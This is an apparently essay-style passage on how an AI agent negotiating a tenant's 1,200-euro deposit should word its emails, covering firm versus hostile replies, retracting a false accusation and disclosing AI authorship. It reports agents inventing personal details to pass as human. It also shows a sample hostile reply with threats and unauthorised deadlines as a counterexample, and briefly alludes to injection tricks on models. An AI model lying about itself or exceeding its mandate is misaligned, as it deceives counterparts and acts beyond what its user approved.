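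### The deposit reply written three ways

The clerk has written, "As I said, this is being handled. Please stop sending these." The agent still doesn't know whether the office has phoned the tenant.

| Version | Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "You have never told us anything." | Contradicts the clerk, and is false if the office phoned |
| | "You are obviously stalling." | Asserts a motive that no document supports |
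| | "Pay the full 1,200 euros by noon tomorrow." | Gives an order, with a deadline the tenant didn't set |
| | "Otherwise we will see you in court." | Makes a threat the tenant hasn't authorised |
| Yielding | "I'm so sorry to have bothered you about this." | Treats the claim itself as the offence |
| | "I'm sure you're doing everything you can." | Accepts an explanation the clerk hasn't given |
| | "The tenant would be happy to get most of it back." | Reveals a private limit and invites a deduction |
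| | "We'll wait to hear from you." | Gives up on getting a date |
| Firm and courteous | "Thank you for confirming that this is in hand." | Acknowledges the reply without agreeing that it is enough |
| | "I'm sorry about the three emails in nine days, and I may have missed an earlier message from you." | Apologises for something specific and allows that "As I said" may be true |
| | "The lease gave 30 days to return the 1,200 euros, and today is day 40." | States the claim from the document, with no motive attached |
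| | "Which day should the tenant expect the payment?" | Asks one question that an honest clerk can answer in a word |
| | "If you need a document from us, I can send it today." | Pairs the firm point with a cooperative one |
| | "I won't write again before Monday." | Respects the request to stop, but only until a fixed day |

The hostile and yielding replies both go beyond the mandate. The hostile one turns the tenant's preference into a condition, and the yielding one hints at a deduction the tenant never approved. Each also depends on a single reading of the clerk's message being right. The third reply works tolerably well whether the office has approved the payment, is waiting for the landlord or is stalling.

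The sentence about the lease is the riskiest in the reply, because the clerk already knows the payment is late and may respond by citing another clause. If the tenant cares more about the reference than about a written record, the agent can leave that sentence out until Monday. The agent should also record the promise not to write before Monday, and keep that promise.

### Withdrawing an accusation

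Suppose the agent sent the hostile version and copied in the landlord. The next morning the tenant finds a voicemail from the office, left the previous week, saying that the money will arrive on Friday. The agent could send this, once the tenant has approved it:

> Yesterday I wrote that you were stalling and had never told us anything. Both statements were wrong. Your colleague left the tenant a message last week giving Friday as the payment date. I withdraw the accusation, the deadline and the threat of court, and I'm sorry. I have copied in everyone who received yesterday's email. We'll look out for the 1,200 euros on Friday.

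The email repeats the accusation, though this feels awkward, because "Sorry for any confusion" would leave the clerk and the landlord unsure what the agent was taking back. It cancels the deadline and the threat separately, because someone at the office may already have passed them to a lawyer. It keeps the claim to the money, because that claim was correct all along.

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) had people rate apologies made up of different elements. Accepting responsibility mattered most, followed by an offer to put things right, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. "I'm sorry if you felt accused" doesn't accept responsibility. Neither does blaming the software, at least when the tenant does it, because the tenant chose to use it.

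An agent can express regret without giving anything up. Correcting the record in front of the landlord weakens the tenant's standing somewhat, and cancelling the deadline gives up a means of pressure, so both should be more convincing than a more strongly worded apology. The MIT competition provides no evidence on this, because its agents almost never apologised.

The agent also needs to correct its own notes, or an accusation it recorded yesterday may bias how it reads the next email. But it doesn't need to apologise for a suspicion it never voiced, since writing "I no longer think you're dishonest" would only tell the clerk that it once thought so.

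### Saying that an AI is writing

The clerk may take three emails in nine days as a sign that the tenant is angry. If the clerk knows that an AI agent sent them on a schedule, there is a harmless explanation for their frequency, which annoyed the clerk most. The clerk can also see that the agent may not know about last week's phone call.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI can lose some goodwill. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a program. The program was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought it was human. A clerk may likewise put off answering an email if they know that no person is waiting for the reply. A dishonest counterpart who knows they are dealing with a model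 may also try tricks that work on models but not on most people, like the one Inject+Voss used.

Not disclosing that an AI wrote a reply can hurt the user if the reader guesses, and readers now have plenty of practice at guessing. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied people chatting with the help of AI-suggested replies. Using the suggestions made people seem more cooperative to their partners, but people came across worse when their partners suspected them of using AI.

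An agent that passes for a person also tends to invent personal details. In Anthropic's marketplace, one agent blamed a slow reply on moving into a new place, and in the Toronto keyboard sale, the agent claimed to be there when a buyer was at the door. When such a detail turns out to be false, the counterpart has a real reason to suspect bad faith.

I'd have the agent say in its first email that it is an AI, since the clerk will be angrier to learn this from the tenant on day 40. It could write, "This is an AI agent writing for the tenant. I can arrange dates and send documents, but only the tenant can agree to a deduction. If you'd rather speak to the tenant, the number is below." The clerk then knows what the agent can agree to and how to reach a person. Nobody seems to have tested how such a message affects a dispute over money, but a company with thousands of open disputes could add it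 to half of its agents' first emails and compare how many disputes end in payment, how many get no further reply and how many go to a lawyer.
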